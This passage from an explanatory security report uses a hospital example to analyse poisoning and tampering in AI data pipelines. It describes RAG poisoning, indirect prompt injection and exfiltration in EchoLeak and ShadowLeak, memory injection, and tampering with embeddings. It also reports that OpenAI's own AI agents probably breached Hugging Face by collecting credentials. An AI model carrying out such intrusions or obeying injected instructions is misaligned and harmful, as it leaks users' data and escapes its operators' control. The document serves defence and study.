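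Most of the researchers' examples are software, such as updates, installers and virtual machines. They don't mention any training data, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI pipelines. But an attacker who controls the software that prepares training data can alter all of that data. In one case that comes close, documentation for a tool related to Anaconda, a software distribution that many data scientists use, sent readers to an unowned bucket for an installer. The researchers couldn't tell whether Anaconda had once owned the bucket or someone had mistyped an address that others then copied.

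TLS doesn't help here, because the files come from Amazon's genuine servers no matter who owns the bucket. The Linux package managers apt and yum, however, check a digital signature on what they download, so they would have rejected a forged update from the bucket's new owner. A script that fetched an unsigned file from another bucket checked only the connection.

An abandoned address can stay dangerous for years. One software project removed a bucket from its documentation in March 2015, and requests for its installer were still arriving when watchTowr registered the bucket's name. Schneier (2025) points out in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* that the original owner also has trouble repairing the damage, because it has lost the channel it would use to send out a fix. Amazon has taken over almost all of the 150 buckets and withdrawn their names from use. In The Record's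 *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, watchTowr's chief executive, Benjamin Harris, compares the situation to receiving a previous homeowner's mail. The risk is greater than with misdirected mail, because a bucket's new owner can also reply, and the software will accept the reply as genuine.

Criminals already use abandoned addresses. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, Portal and Burton (2025) traced a case at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency had given up a site on Microsoft's cloud but left in place the DNS record (an entry in the internet's directory of names) that pointed to it. In February 2025 a group created a new site with the old name and could then publish under cdc.gov. The group also hijacked addresses belonging to Australia's health department and the American hospital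 operator Dignity Health.

The pages under cdc.gov advertised pornography and led visitors to scams. A more patient intruder could have published a false dose table there instead, and a collector that trusts every page under cdc.gov would have accepted it. The hospital should therefore approve exact site names instead of whole domains, and remove a name when its owner stops using it. Portal and Burton add that finding abandoned cloud addresses takes skill and large archives of DNS data, so the attack takes more effort than the low price of registering an address suggests.

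In July 2026, an intruder breached Hugging Face, which hosts data sets and models for much of the AI industry. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the attack began with a malicious data set that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. OpenAI later concluded, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public data sets. If someone had, pipelines that always fetch the latest version would have received the altered data from the genuine host over an encrypted connection.

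### A hash taken at review

To stop split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers compute a hash of each image when they compile the list, and publish it with the link. The downloader then hashes the image it receives and discards it if the two hashes differ. Someone who buys the domain can replace the image but cannot produce a different one with the same hash. The hash must come from the maintainers, because if it came from the same website as the image, the buyer could replace both.

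After the researchers contacted the maintainers, hashes were added to six of the ten data sets, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. They told Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about frontrunning. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

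Publishing hashes doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face data sets, had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Three large data sets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes at all. The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large data set of the previous decade. The reviewers are right that the paper breaks no established defence, but a threat model has to describe the protection a pipeline actually has.

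Maintainers also have a reason to leave the check optional. The researchers compared the original 2018 images of Conceptual Captions 3M with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A strict check would have discarded them all and left a third of the data set. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a false image to match it.

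A strict check would be dangerous for the hospital because it would reject every bulletin whose dose had changed, and the index would slowly fill with outdated advice. A new bulletin also has no earlier version to compare with. Data that developers crawl from the open web has the same problem, according to the NSA guidance in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's edition (2025).

The hospital can still use hashes to decide which bulletins a pharmacist should read. It should compute them from the drug, dose and unit in the parsed record, because a new banner or date on the web page would otherwise set off an alarm every night. If 15 of 3,000 bulletins change and each takes five minutes to review, a pharmacist needs 75 minutes. The pharmacist has to decide whether each change is genuine, ideally by checking it against a source the manufacturer doesn't run, such as the drug regulator's database.

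It would also help to check for the two signs that Carlini and colleagues used in their search for past attacks. If a bulletin has changed and its domain has a new registration date, the hospital should stop collecting from that address until someone has spoken to the manufacturer. This check would catch someone who bought a lapsed domain, but it would miss a break-in at the manufacturer's own site or a hijack like the one at the CDC, where the main domain never changed hands.

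Checking addresses also looks more worthwhile than it did in the hospital's attack tree, where taking over a lapsed address cost $200. watchTowr paid about $3 per bucket. At that price, excluding the work of finding the address, the whole route costs $53 and becomes the cheapest attack, ahead of the staff page at $170. Removing lapsed addresses would then raise the cost of the cheapest attack from $53 to $170, while requiring approval for staff edits would not raise it by itself.

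### Random times and a waiting period

Against frontrunning, Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, so that the attacker can't tell when an article's turn will come. Suppose a false edit survives for a time Δ and the snapshot takes a time T. The chance that the edit misses the snapshot is

1 − Δ/T

Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If the snapshot captured articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90% of malicious edits would miss it. The remaining 10% is more than the 6.5% they estimated for the present system, but the figures are not comparable because the 6.5% comes from assumptions that deliberately favour the defender. The paper therefore doesn't show how much random ordering would reduce the attack's success.

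Wikipedia could also delay each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors catch about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the share that get through from 50% to 10%. Neither measure works well for articles that few people watch, or for subtle changes that a human reader would not recognise as wrong. An attacker with several accounts could also keep restoring the same edit.

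The hospital's collector has the same weakness if it visits every site at 2 a.m. If a manufacturer takes 30 minutes to notice a forged page, an attacker who publishes one at 1:50 succeeds every time. If the collector visits at a random time of day, the chance of success falls to 0.5/24, or about 2%. But the hospital collects daily, so the attacker can keep trying, and after 30 attempts the chance of at least one success is 47%. Each success would mislead clinicians for about a day, until the next visit replaced the record.

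A waiting period would protect the hospital better. The collector could fetch a changed bulletin again at a random time the next day and accept it only if the two copies agree. A forgery that the manufacturer removes within half an hour would almost always fail this test, but the owner of a lapsed domain would pass it by leaving the forgery online. Wikipedia can count on editors to look at a page during the waiting period, whereas nobody may be watching an abandoned website. A pharmacist therefore still has to review the change.

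Waiting also delays genuine corrections, such as a halved maximum dose. For such changes, a pharmacist should phone the manufacturer at once and release the bulletin as soon as someone there confirms it. The phone number has to come from the hospital's own files, because a forged bulletin could include a false one.

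## Tampering with stored data and search indexes, 2024 to 2026

Storage tampering is an unauthorised change to data after the pipeline has accepted it. For example, after a pharmacist has confirmed a new dose with the manufacturer by phone and released the bulletin, someone with write access to the hospital's database can still change the dose. The checks on sources and formats don't catch this because they ran before the change.

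### Where the data is kept

The hospital's data-flow diagram has one store, the search index. A working pipeline usually keeps several versions of the same data, often with different administrators, and an analyst should draw each one separately.

| Store | What it holds | Who can write to it | Effect of a silent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw files | Bulletins and staff pages as the collector received them | The collector, storage administrators, backup software | The false dose returns whenever the pipeline rebuilds its other stores |
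| Cleaned data set | Parsed records | The parser, data engineers | The false dose reaches both the index and the classifier |
| Feature store | Values calculated from the records for the classifier, such as each drug's average dose | The program that calculates them, data scientists | The classifier misjudges prescriptions although every record is correct |
| Search index | Passages with their embeddings and labels | The embedding step, index administrators | The assistant gives a wrong answer or misses the right passage |
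| Caches | Recent passages and answers, kept to save time | The assistant's software and its operators | Clinicians get the old answer after someone has corrected the record |
| Third-party hosts | Data sets and models that the hospital downloads | The host's staff, anyone with the publisher's account | Every customer that downloads the next version receives the change |

An assistant with a long-term memory has one more store of this kind.

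If an intruder altered only the index, the hospital's engineers can rebuild it from the raw files, but if the intruder altered the raw files, the rebuilt index will still contain the false dose. The raw files therefore need the strictest protection, and after a suspected break-in the team should check them before rebuilding anything.

The five additional stores add three entries each to the hospital's STRIDE list, raising it from 66 to 81 before counting the new data flows. The analyst should draw a third-party host as a store, because the chart has no tampering entry for outside parties.

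### What a document's hash leaves out

An entry in a search index contains a passage, its embedding, a label for its source and often an access tag, which determines who may see it. A hash of the original document covers only that document, so an intruder can change the embedding, label or tag without causing the hash check to fail.

A false source label could make an unreviewed staff page look like a manufacturer's bulletin. A changed access tag could show unpublished pages to everyone or hide a safety warning from clinicians. The embedding determines whether the retriever finds a passage. Suppose the retriever sends the language model the five passages with the highest similarity scores, and the bulletin with the correct dose ranks fifth at 0.90, ahead of a passage at 0.89. If an intruder changes the bulletin's embedding so that it scores 0.88, it drops to sixth and the model never receives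 it.

The hospital could recompute the embedding from the text and compare it with the stored one. They may not match exactly, because computers round differently and many databases compress embeddings. Qdrant, a popular vector database (one that searches embeddings), stores each number as an 8-bit integer by default, according to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a paper on hiding stolen data in embeddings. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and an attacker can make any change that stays within it.

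If all embeddings have length one, moving an embedding by a distance ε changes its score by at most ε. Someone who lowers one passage and raises another can close a gap of at most 2ε. The ranking is therefore certain to be safe if the margin m between the last passage retrieved and the best one left out satisfies

m > 2ε

With a tolerance of 0.01, the margin of 0.01 in the example is too small.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) studies this problem in offline RAG systems, which receive text and embeddings together in a signed package. The margins were small in every text collection tested. Even a tolerance just wide enough for rounding differences exposed some questions to attack, and one calibrated for 8-bit arithmetic exposed 98–100% of questions. The attacks require write access to the package or the database, so the figures apply only to attackers with that access, such as an insider or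 a compromised publisher.

The hospital can avoid the tolerance by hashing the whole entry, including the embedding, label and tag, after the database has stored it in its final form. It should keep this hash outside the index. Later checks can compare exact values. They would not detect a fault in the embedding step, because the hash would be computed from that step's output, whether or not it was correct.

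### Databases without a login

Vector databases generally offer logins and permissions, encryption, and logs of who queried what, as *VectorSmuggle* describes. These features control access to the data but don't show whether someone with valid permissions has altered an embedding.

In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 servers on the internet running Chroma, an open-source vector database, and 406 of them returned data without requiring a login. Chroma's authentication is off by default. Most of the open databases seemed to be experiments with little unique data, but some appeared to supply data, such as rental property details, to working chatbots.

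The survey measured who could read the data. UpGuard also showed, on a demonstration database, that an anonymous visitor could add misleading documents and delete or replace correct ones. UpGuard reports no case of an outsider doing this to someone else's database, so the number of altered indexes remains unknown.

The problem extends beyond Chroma. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) covers six other search products and mentions documents about uranium mining that anyone could search. Turning on the login may not be enough. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes a way to bypass authentication in older versions of the vector database Milvus. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fix it.

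In the hospital's attack tree, the route through the index costs $2,100, including $2,000 to obtain an administrator's credentials. If the index requires no login, the route costs $100. The route through a lapsed web address is still cheaper, at $53. But if the hospital removed its lapsed addresses, the attacker's cheapest route would be the index at $100, rather than the staff page at $170.

### Deleted documents that still supply answers

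An AI system can also give wrong answers because its search index still includes deleted documents. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions from a company's shared documents. Copilot updates its search index periodically, so it can use a document that no longer exists.

In one scenario, a saleswoman puts a false sales report on the shared drive and later deletes it. When a director asks about sales, Copilot still gives the false figures and cites a link that no longer works, so the director cannot check the report or see who wrote it. The same delay in dropping removed files can expose a confidential document that its owner shared by mistake, even if the owner withdrew it before anyone opened it.

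To measure how long Copilot kept using removed content, the researchers repeated the same question until the answer changed. After they deleted the false document, Copilot used it for another 42 seconds on average. When they removed only the false text and kept the document, the delay was 74 seconds. For genuine documents, the corresponding delays were 164 and 183 seconds. These measurements come from one product in 2024, so they are weak evidence of the delay in other systems.

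Three minutes gives an attacker little time, but a false figure can last longer if someone copies the answer into a new document. The index then adds that document, which has an honest author, and deleting the original report no longer removes the figure. If the company's provenance records show which sources each document drew on, the security team can find the copies, but an answer pasted by hand would probably not appear in those records.

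If the hospital updated its index only at 2 a.m., a dose that a manufacturer withdrew at 9 a.m. could appear in answers for another 17 hours. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that constant updating slows responses and takes more computing power, and they consider some delay acceptable for public documents or non-binding advice. The bulletins are public, but clinicians act on the doses in them. The hospital could keep a list of withdrawn records and check the five retrieved passages against it before they reach the language model. It should also clear any cached answers that used those records.

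### Hashes, signatures and a log

An administrator who can change a record can usually change a hash stored beside it as well. To make this harder, engineers can chain the hashes together. The software computes each entry's hash from the new record and the previous hash, so that every hash depends on all the earlier records:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

A toy version that covers only doses shows the effect. Starting from a hash of 0, it multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the new dose and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Four records contain doses of 50, 75, 100 and 25 micrograms, and an intruder changes the second dose to 750.

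| Entry | Original dose | Original hash | Dose after tampering | Hash of the altered chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 31 | 750 | 27 |
| 3 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 84 |
| 4 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 83 |

If the intruder changes only the dose, the software calculates 27 for the second entry but finds 31 stored there, which shows that this entry is wrong. A more careful intruder also replaces the last three hashes with 27, 84 and 83. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who kept the original final hash, 22, elsewhere can detect the change. To find the altered entry, the team would need a backup or saved copies of the earlier hashes.

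The toy function is too weak for real use because a dose of 172 would give the same hash as 75. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second record that matches a given record's hash.

Each revision needs a digital signature to identify who made it, because a hash doesn't. The editor signs the revision with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures would also show which employee edited a staff page, which the hospital's records don't.

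Even when every record has a valid signature, an intruder can delete a record or replace it with an older version whose signature is still valid. An append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, makes both attacks detectable. The latest entry for each drug shows which version is current, and a missing entry breaks the chain linking the entries. When a pharmacist corrects a dose, the log records it as a new entry.

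The signing key also has to be inaccessible to the database administrators. If the stolen account that gives access to the index can also sign records, that route still costs the attacker $2,100. If the attacker has to spend another $3,000 breaking into a separate system, the cost rises to $5,100.

Finally, the software has to verify data at the time of use. A check at midnight would miss a change made at 1 a.m., before training starts at 2 a.m. The hospital should therefore verify every training record immediately before the run, and the five retrieved entries before adding them to the prompt.

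The hospital has to check the entire index regularly, because checking only the five retrieved entries would not reveal the bulletin that an intruder had pushed down to sixth place. The embeddings take up 400 megabytes (100,000 entries of 1,000 four-byte numbers each). An ordinary computer can hash that amount in seconds, so the hospital could repeat the check every few minutes.

### A valid signature on a false dose

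*Signed but Steerable* points out that a signature on embeddings shows who published them but not whether they correspond to the text. A signed pharmacy record has the same limitation. If a pharmacist types 500 instead of 50 and signs the record, every later check will confirm that the pharmacist signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the dose is right. A thief with the pharmacist's key can also sign a forgery that passes the same checks.

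The hospital could require two pharmacists to sign every changed dose. That would stop a thief with one key and catch some typing errors, as long as the second pharmacist checks the dose against the source instead of the first pharmacist's entry. Once the hospital knows roughly when someone stole a key, it can also use the log to find every record signed with that key since then and review them by hand.

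### The joint guidance of May 2025

Government agencies recommend most of these controls. The NSA (2025) announced the joint guidance on AI data security on 22 May 2025, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI as its American partners.

The guidance covers three areas of risk. The first is the data supply chain, meaning data and models that other parties supply. The second is maliciously modified data, which includes deliberate poisoning, though that part also covers missing metadata, statistical bias and accidental duplicates. The third is data drift, a change in a system's input data that makes its training out of date, for example when an earlier pipeline step starts sending kilometres instead of miles.

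It then recommends ten practices, listed here from the edition of the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

| Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Use authoritative sources where possible, and record the data's path in a signed, append-only log |
| 2. Integrity in storage and transport | Use checksums and hashes to detect changes |
| 3. Digital signatures | Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a revision sign it |
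| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Process sensitive data in isolated, protected computing environments |
| 5. Classification and access control | Sort data by sensitivity, restrict access accordingly, and generally classify an AI system's output like its input |
| 6. Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing |
| 7. Secure storage | Use devices whose cryptographic parts meet a recognised US standard |
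| 8. Privacy-preserving techniques | Mask personal details, add statistical noise or train on data that stays in separate places |
| 9. Secure deletion | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them |
| 10. Continuing risk assessment | Review risks regularly and learn from incidents |

Practices 1 to 3 help most against tampering. Encrypting stored data protects it from someone who steals the disk, but an intruder with an authorised account can still change it.

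For stored training data, the guidance recommends an append-only, signed database where feasible. The owner should verify the database's certificate each time a training run accesses it and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. The hospital can easily follow this advice because it can usually keep using the previous day's classifier for another day. A company that has to stop an expensive training run has more reason to ignore a failed check, so it should decide in advance who may override one.

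An append-only database can conflict with the need to remove data. The guidance acknowledges that owners may have to delete outdated material. If the log stores a hash of each record instead of its text, the hospital can delete the text without breaking the chain.

The advice on drift is less reliable against a patient attacker. According to the guidance, gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones an attack. That may hold for most cases, but Barreno and colleagues showed in 2006 how an attacker can shift a detector's baseline for normal traffic in small steps. The hospital should investigate a slow rise in the recorded doses of one drug even if no single night looks unusual.

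### Provenance from data set to model

In *Atlas*, Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose a system that would let the hospital check how the supplier of its language model handled the training data, without access to the data.

Atlas tracks a model through data processing, training, evaluation and deployment. At each stage, software hashes all inputs and outputs. The work runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to interfere. The software then signs a record of the stage with a key generated inside that environment. Each record includes the hashes of the signed records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace the finished model back to its original data.

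The records go into an append-only log structured as a Merkle tree. Each node holds a hash computed from the two below it, up to a single hash at the top. An auditor needs only about 20 other hashes to confirm that one record among a million belongs to the tree, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The log also holds the expected hashes of approved data and software. The verification service compares each input with these hashes before the next stage uses it.

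The threat model covers dishonest or compromised computing providers, hosts and producers of data and models. It assumes that the log's operators, the auditors and the model's users are trustworthy, that the hardware and cryptography work correctly and have no known weaknesses, and that the participants manage their keys, networks and access controls properly. It excludes physical attacks, attacks that extract secrets from a processor's side effects such as timing, and attacks on the finished model through its inputs.

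Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype and used it while fine-tuning two models, the language model BERT and a reranker, which reorders retrieved passages by relevance. In every one of what they call preliminary tests, training took less than 8% longer. They based their security analysis on the system's design and reported no attempts to break it. The prototype also lacked full support for graphics processors, which developers use to train most large models.

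Even if the assumptions hold, Atlas can only show that the approved data went through the approved steps. If the data was already poisoned when someone recorded its expected hash, Atlas would confirm that the poisoned version reached the model unchanged.

### When the host is compromised

Atlas lists hosts among the possible attackers because a single intrusion at a host could alter data for many customers. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 raised this concern, though the company found no evidence of tampering with its public data sets.

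Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, also reports unauthorised access to a limited number of internal data sets. The company was then still investigating whether the breach had affected customers' data. Its later report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states that the intruder accessed five customer data sets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. No other customer-facing data sets or models were affected.

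These findings depend on what the investigators could examine. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company found no database write from the machines it examined, and calls this a bounded finding. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone altered hosted training data, but customers who did not record hashes before the breach have to trust the company's logs on this point.

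Suppose the hospital downloads its embedding model from Hugging Face. If it recorded the model's hash in June, it can download the same version again and compare its hash with the recorded one. If it took its first hash in August, a match would show only that the file has not changed since August.

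## Poisoned content in retrieval, 2024 to 2026

A record that was already false when the pipeline accepted it passes every later check for tampering. In a retrieval-augmented system, it can mislead a clinician the same day, without retraining.

Retrieval also reduces the access an attacker needs. To get false text to the hospital's assistant, an attacker only needs to publish it on a page that the collector visits. If the assistant searched the open web, a comment on a public forum might be enough. An attacker who can use the assistant can then ask the question, see whether the false answer appears and revise the text if it doesn't. Someone who poisons pretraining data can't get this feedback until the developer releases the model.

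### Ranking and persuasion

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. The retriever must rank it among the few passages it returns, and the language model must then adopt its claim. The probability of success is therefore

P(retrieved) × P(followed, given retrieved)

The second factor counts only cases in which the model received the passage, so the formula holds even if the two events are related. If the hospital's retriever returns a forged bulletin for 60% of the relevant questions and the model adopts its dose in half of those cases, 30% of the answers (0.6 × 0.5) are wrong.

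The hospital's attack tree ended with a false dose in the index. The analysts can extend it to a wrong answer by adding the two conditions as further steps under an AND. The route through a lapsed domain had a 0.4 chance of getting the dose into the index, and once it is there, the chance that both conditions are met is 0.3. The route's chance of producing a wrong answer to any one relevant question is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

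To test the attack, Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions for each of three text collections and picked a wrong answer to each question. They added five forged texts per question, and the retriever returned five passages per question. Their simulated attacker knew the exact question but could not read the collection or query the language model. The table shows the results for Google's PaLM 2 when the attacker also had no access to the retriever.

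| Collection | Texts | Correct answers without an attack | Share of retrieved passages that were forged | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 83% | 89% | 91% |

In this setting, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across eight language models. Five texts make up only 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection, but the collection's size hardly matters because a forged passage competes only with the passages closest to the question. Even a collection of millions may have just a handful of those.

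A poisoned text can be retrieved without producing the attacker's answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, texts that merely repeated the question filled every place in the retrieval results but produced the attacker's answer for only 3% of the questions. False statements that were not written to match the question filled 48% of the places and produced the attacker's answer for 69% of the questions.

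In the full attack, the five forged texts usually filled all five places, so the model rarely received a genuine passage that contradicted them. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with only one passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports that both versions of its attack, CorruptRAG, outperformed earlier attacks on several data sets. One forged passage can outweigh several genuine ones when the model processes them together. For example, a forged bulletin might be worded as a correction to an outdated dose, and the model cannot verify the correction from the text alone.

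Other attackers do not need to know how a user will word a question. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes UniC-RAG, which uses a small set of poisoned texts to target many questions. Its success depends on how closely the attacker's sample of questions resembles the ones users ask.

Zou and colleagues tested models from around 2023, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, so their attack success rates don't measure how newer models perform. A newer model might detect that two passages disagree, or that one contradicts its training data. In a simple system like the hospital's, though, a better language model changes only the second factor, because the retriever ranks the passages before the model receives them. If a manufacturer changed a dose last month, even an excellent model has no training data on the new dose to check a passage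 against.

### Short posts in AI search

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured both factors on the open web. They studied deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. Related questions kept leading to the same few pages, so the many searches diluted a single false page less than one might expect.

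The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on platforms where users write the content, mostly Reddit. One agent retrieved the same product-comparison video for 11 different questions.

They then simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the user-written page that came up most often for a topic. Their software inserted the words into the search result before it reached the agent, so nothing false appeared on the web.

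| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the altered result | Reports that named the invented product, given that it did | Reports that named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% range in the study's abstract counts only runs in which the agent received the altered result. Over all runs, the range was 22–37%. Naming a product is also a weaker effect than replacing the correct answer. In one example, the report recommends an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin alongside several real ones.

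Results varied widely by topic. When an agent received the altered result, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the resulting reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. No agent retrieved the targeted page for weight-loss supplements, probably because the searches led mainly to health authorities and similar sites.

The search results contained only short extracts, in which 13 words stand out, so the researchers also had the agents read whole Reddit threads. They added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. The added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

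After a draft of the study became public, moderators of an online medical supplement community recognised that people were posting there to manipulate AI answers, and they tightened their rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested one agent on 460 questions about such substances, most of which American regulators have not approved. The agent received the altered text for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

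The researchers only counted citations for commercial agents and did not attack them, because they could not intercept the agents' searches and refused to post false content on the web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so their exposure may differ greatly. All three agents the researchers attacked ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates measured in those attacks may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

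### False claims and hidden instructions

A forged bulletin might state a false usual dose, such as 500 micrograms, which works because the model treats it as evidence. In indirect prompt injection, the bulletin might instead tell the model to leave out warnings about heart disease, and the model treats that text as an instruction. A pharmacist who compares doses with the regulator's database would catch the false dose but might overlook the instruction, because it contains no claim to check.

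Tran and colleagues also describe triggered attacks, in which the retriever returns the poisoned document only if the question contains a particular phrase. The hospital's test questions would miss such a document because they would not contain the phrase, just as an accuracy test misses a backdoor in a trained model.

False claims can be more effective than injected instructions. Zou and colleagues inserted texts that told the model which answer to give, and these succeeded for 62% to 93% of the questions, depending on the collection. Their false claims succeeded for 91% to 99%. Zou and colleagues also cite studies in which detectors caught injected instructions reliably, with few false alarms.

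Such a detector failed in a real product. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found in January 2025. Copilot searches employees' email as well as shared documents, so an outsider could reach it by emailing an employee instructions that looked like ordinary business text. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, the model could follow the instructions and include confidential details in its answer, formatted so that the employee's software would send them to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

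Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, although the known attack was a demonstration by researchers on a real product. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

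The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. The stolen data would have left from the AI provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network could have missed the theft.

Both attacks need a third condition, because the data must have a way out:

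P(retrieved) × P(followed, given retrieved) × P(data leaves, given followed)

The hospital has the most control over the last factor. If the assistant shows its answers as plain text, cannot visit web addresses and never loads external images, an instruction in a bulletin can still make an answer wrong, but it cannot make the assistant send a patient's details to a stranger by these routes.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend marking outside text in the prompt and telling the model never to follow instructions in it. But the model receives the marks and the text through the same channel, so it may still follow those instructions. Keeping outside emails out of any prompt that contains confidential files would be safer, though Copilot would then miss emails relevant to the question.

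### Poisoned memory

Some agents also store past questions with the reasoning that led to each answer, then retrieve similar cases when a new question arrives. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could poison this memory just by asking questions. Earlier attacks had assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly, which would be storage tampering.

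The MINJA attack leads an agent to produce and store misleading reasoning. In a medical example, the stored reasoning implies that patient A's data is now under patient B's number. When someone later asks for A's prescription, the agent retrieves this reasoning, follows it and returns B's prescription.

The researchers tried the attack on agents for online shopping, medical records and general knowledge questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of their attempts to get a false record into memory succeeded, and the agents produced the intended false reasoning for 76.8% of the targeted questions.

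In their experiment, Dong and colleagues make two assumptions that help the attacker. They assume that all users share one memory, a design they argue is common because it lets an agent learn from more cases. They also assume that the agent uses the requester's feedback to decide whether to store a record, so an attacker can approve a misleading answer. In a busy hospital, the memory would also contain many genuine records about similar requests, and the false ones would have to rank above them.

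If the hospital gave each clinician a separate memory, an attacker would have to take over a clinician's account to poison that clinician's memory. Dong and colleagues consider this feasible, but it is harder than asking the assistant questions. The assistant could also look up which number belongs to which patient in the patient database each time instead of remembering it, which would leave the attacker nothing useful to plant in this case.

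### Restricting and weighting sources

The hospital can avoid many of these attacks by limiting who can write the text that the retriever searches. Zhang and colleagues tested this on one agent by blocking eight platforms with user-written content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The average number of web pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automated quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

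They conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, although the measured loss is tiny. They think the score mainly reflects how well the language model writes and barely reflects the loss of first-hand accounts. That is plausible for restaurant tips, but a hospital loses very little by excluding forum posts about doses. Blocking also misses other pages that the public can edit and genuine websites that attackers have compromised.

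A milder option is to weight sources by how much the hospital trusts them. Xu and colleagues describe one such system, RA-RAG. Suppose the hospital's retriever returns a manufacturer's bulletin and a page from the drug regulator, each with a weight of 3, and three staff pages, each with a weight of 1. If an attacker changes the dose on all three staff pages from 50 to 500 micrograms, the false dose gets 3 points and the true dose gets 6.

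The weights can fail when one source copies another. If the attacker forges the manufacturer's bulletin and the staff copy its dose onto their three pages, the false dose gets 6 points, 3 from the bulletin and 3 from the pages, while the regulator's true dose gets only 3. The hospital should therefore give copied doses no points. The manufacturer and the regulator then tie, and the assistant should refer the question to a pharmacist.

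### Filtering suspicious passages

Filters are meant to remove poisoned passages before the model reads them. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAGuard, which retrieves more passages than the model needs, to dilute the poison, and then applies three tests. The first two use perplexity, because forged text is often awkward and hard to predict. One checks for a large difference in perplexity between the two halves of a passage, and the other checks for high perplexity in either half. The third test removes passages that match the question suspiciously well.

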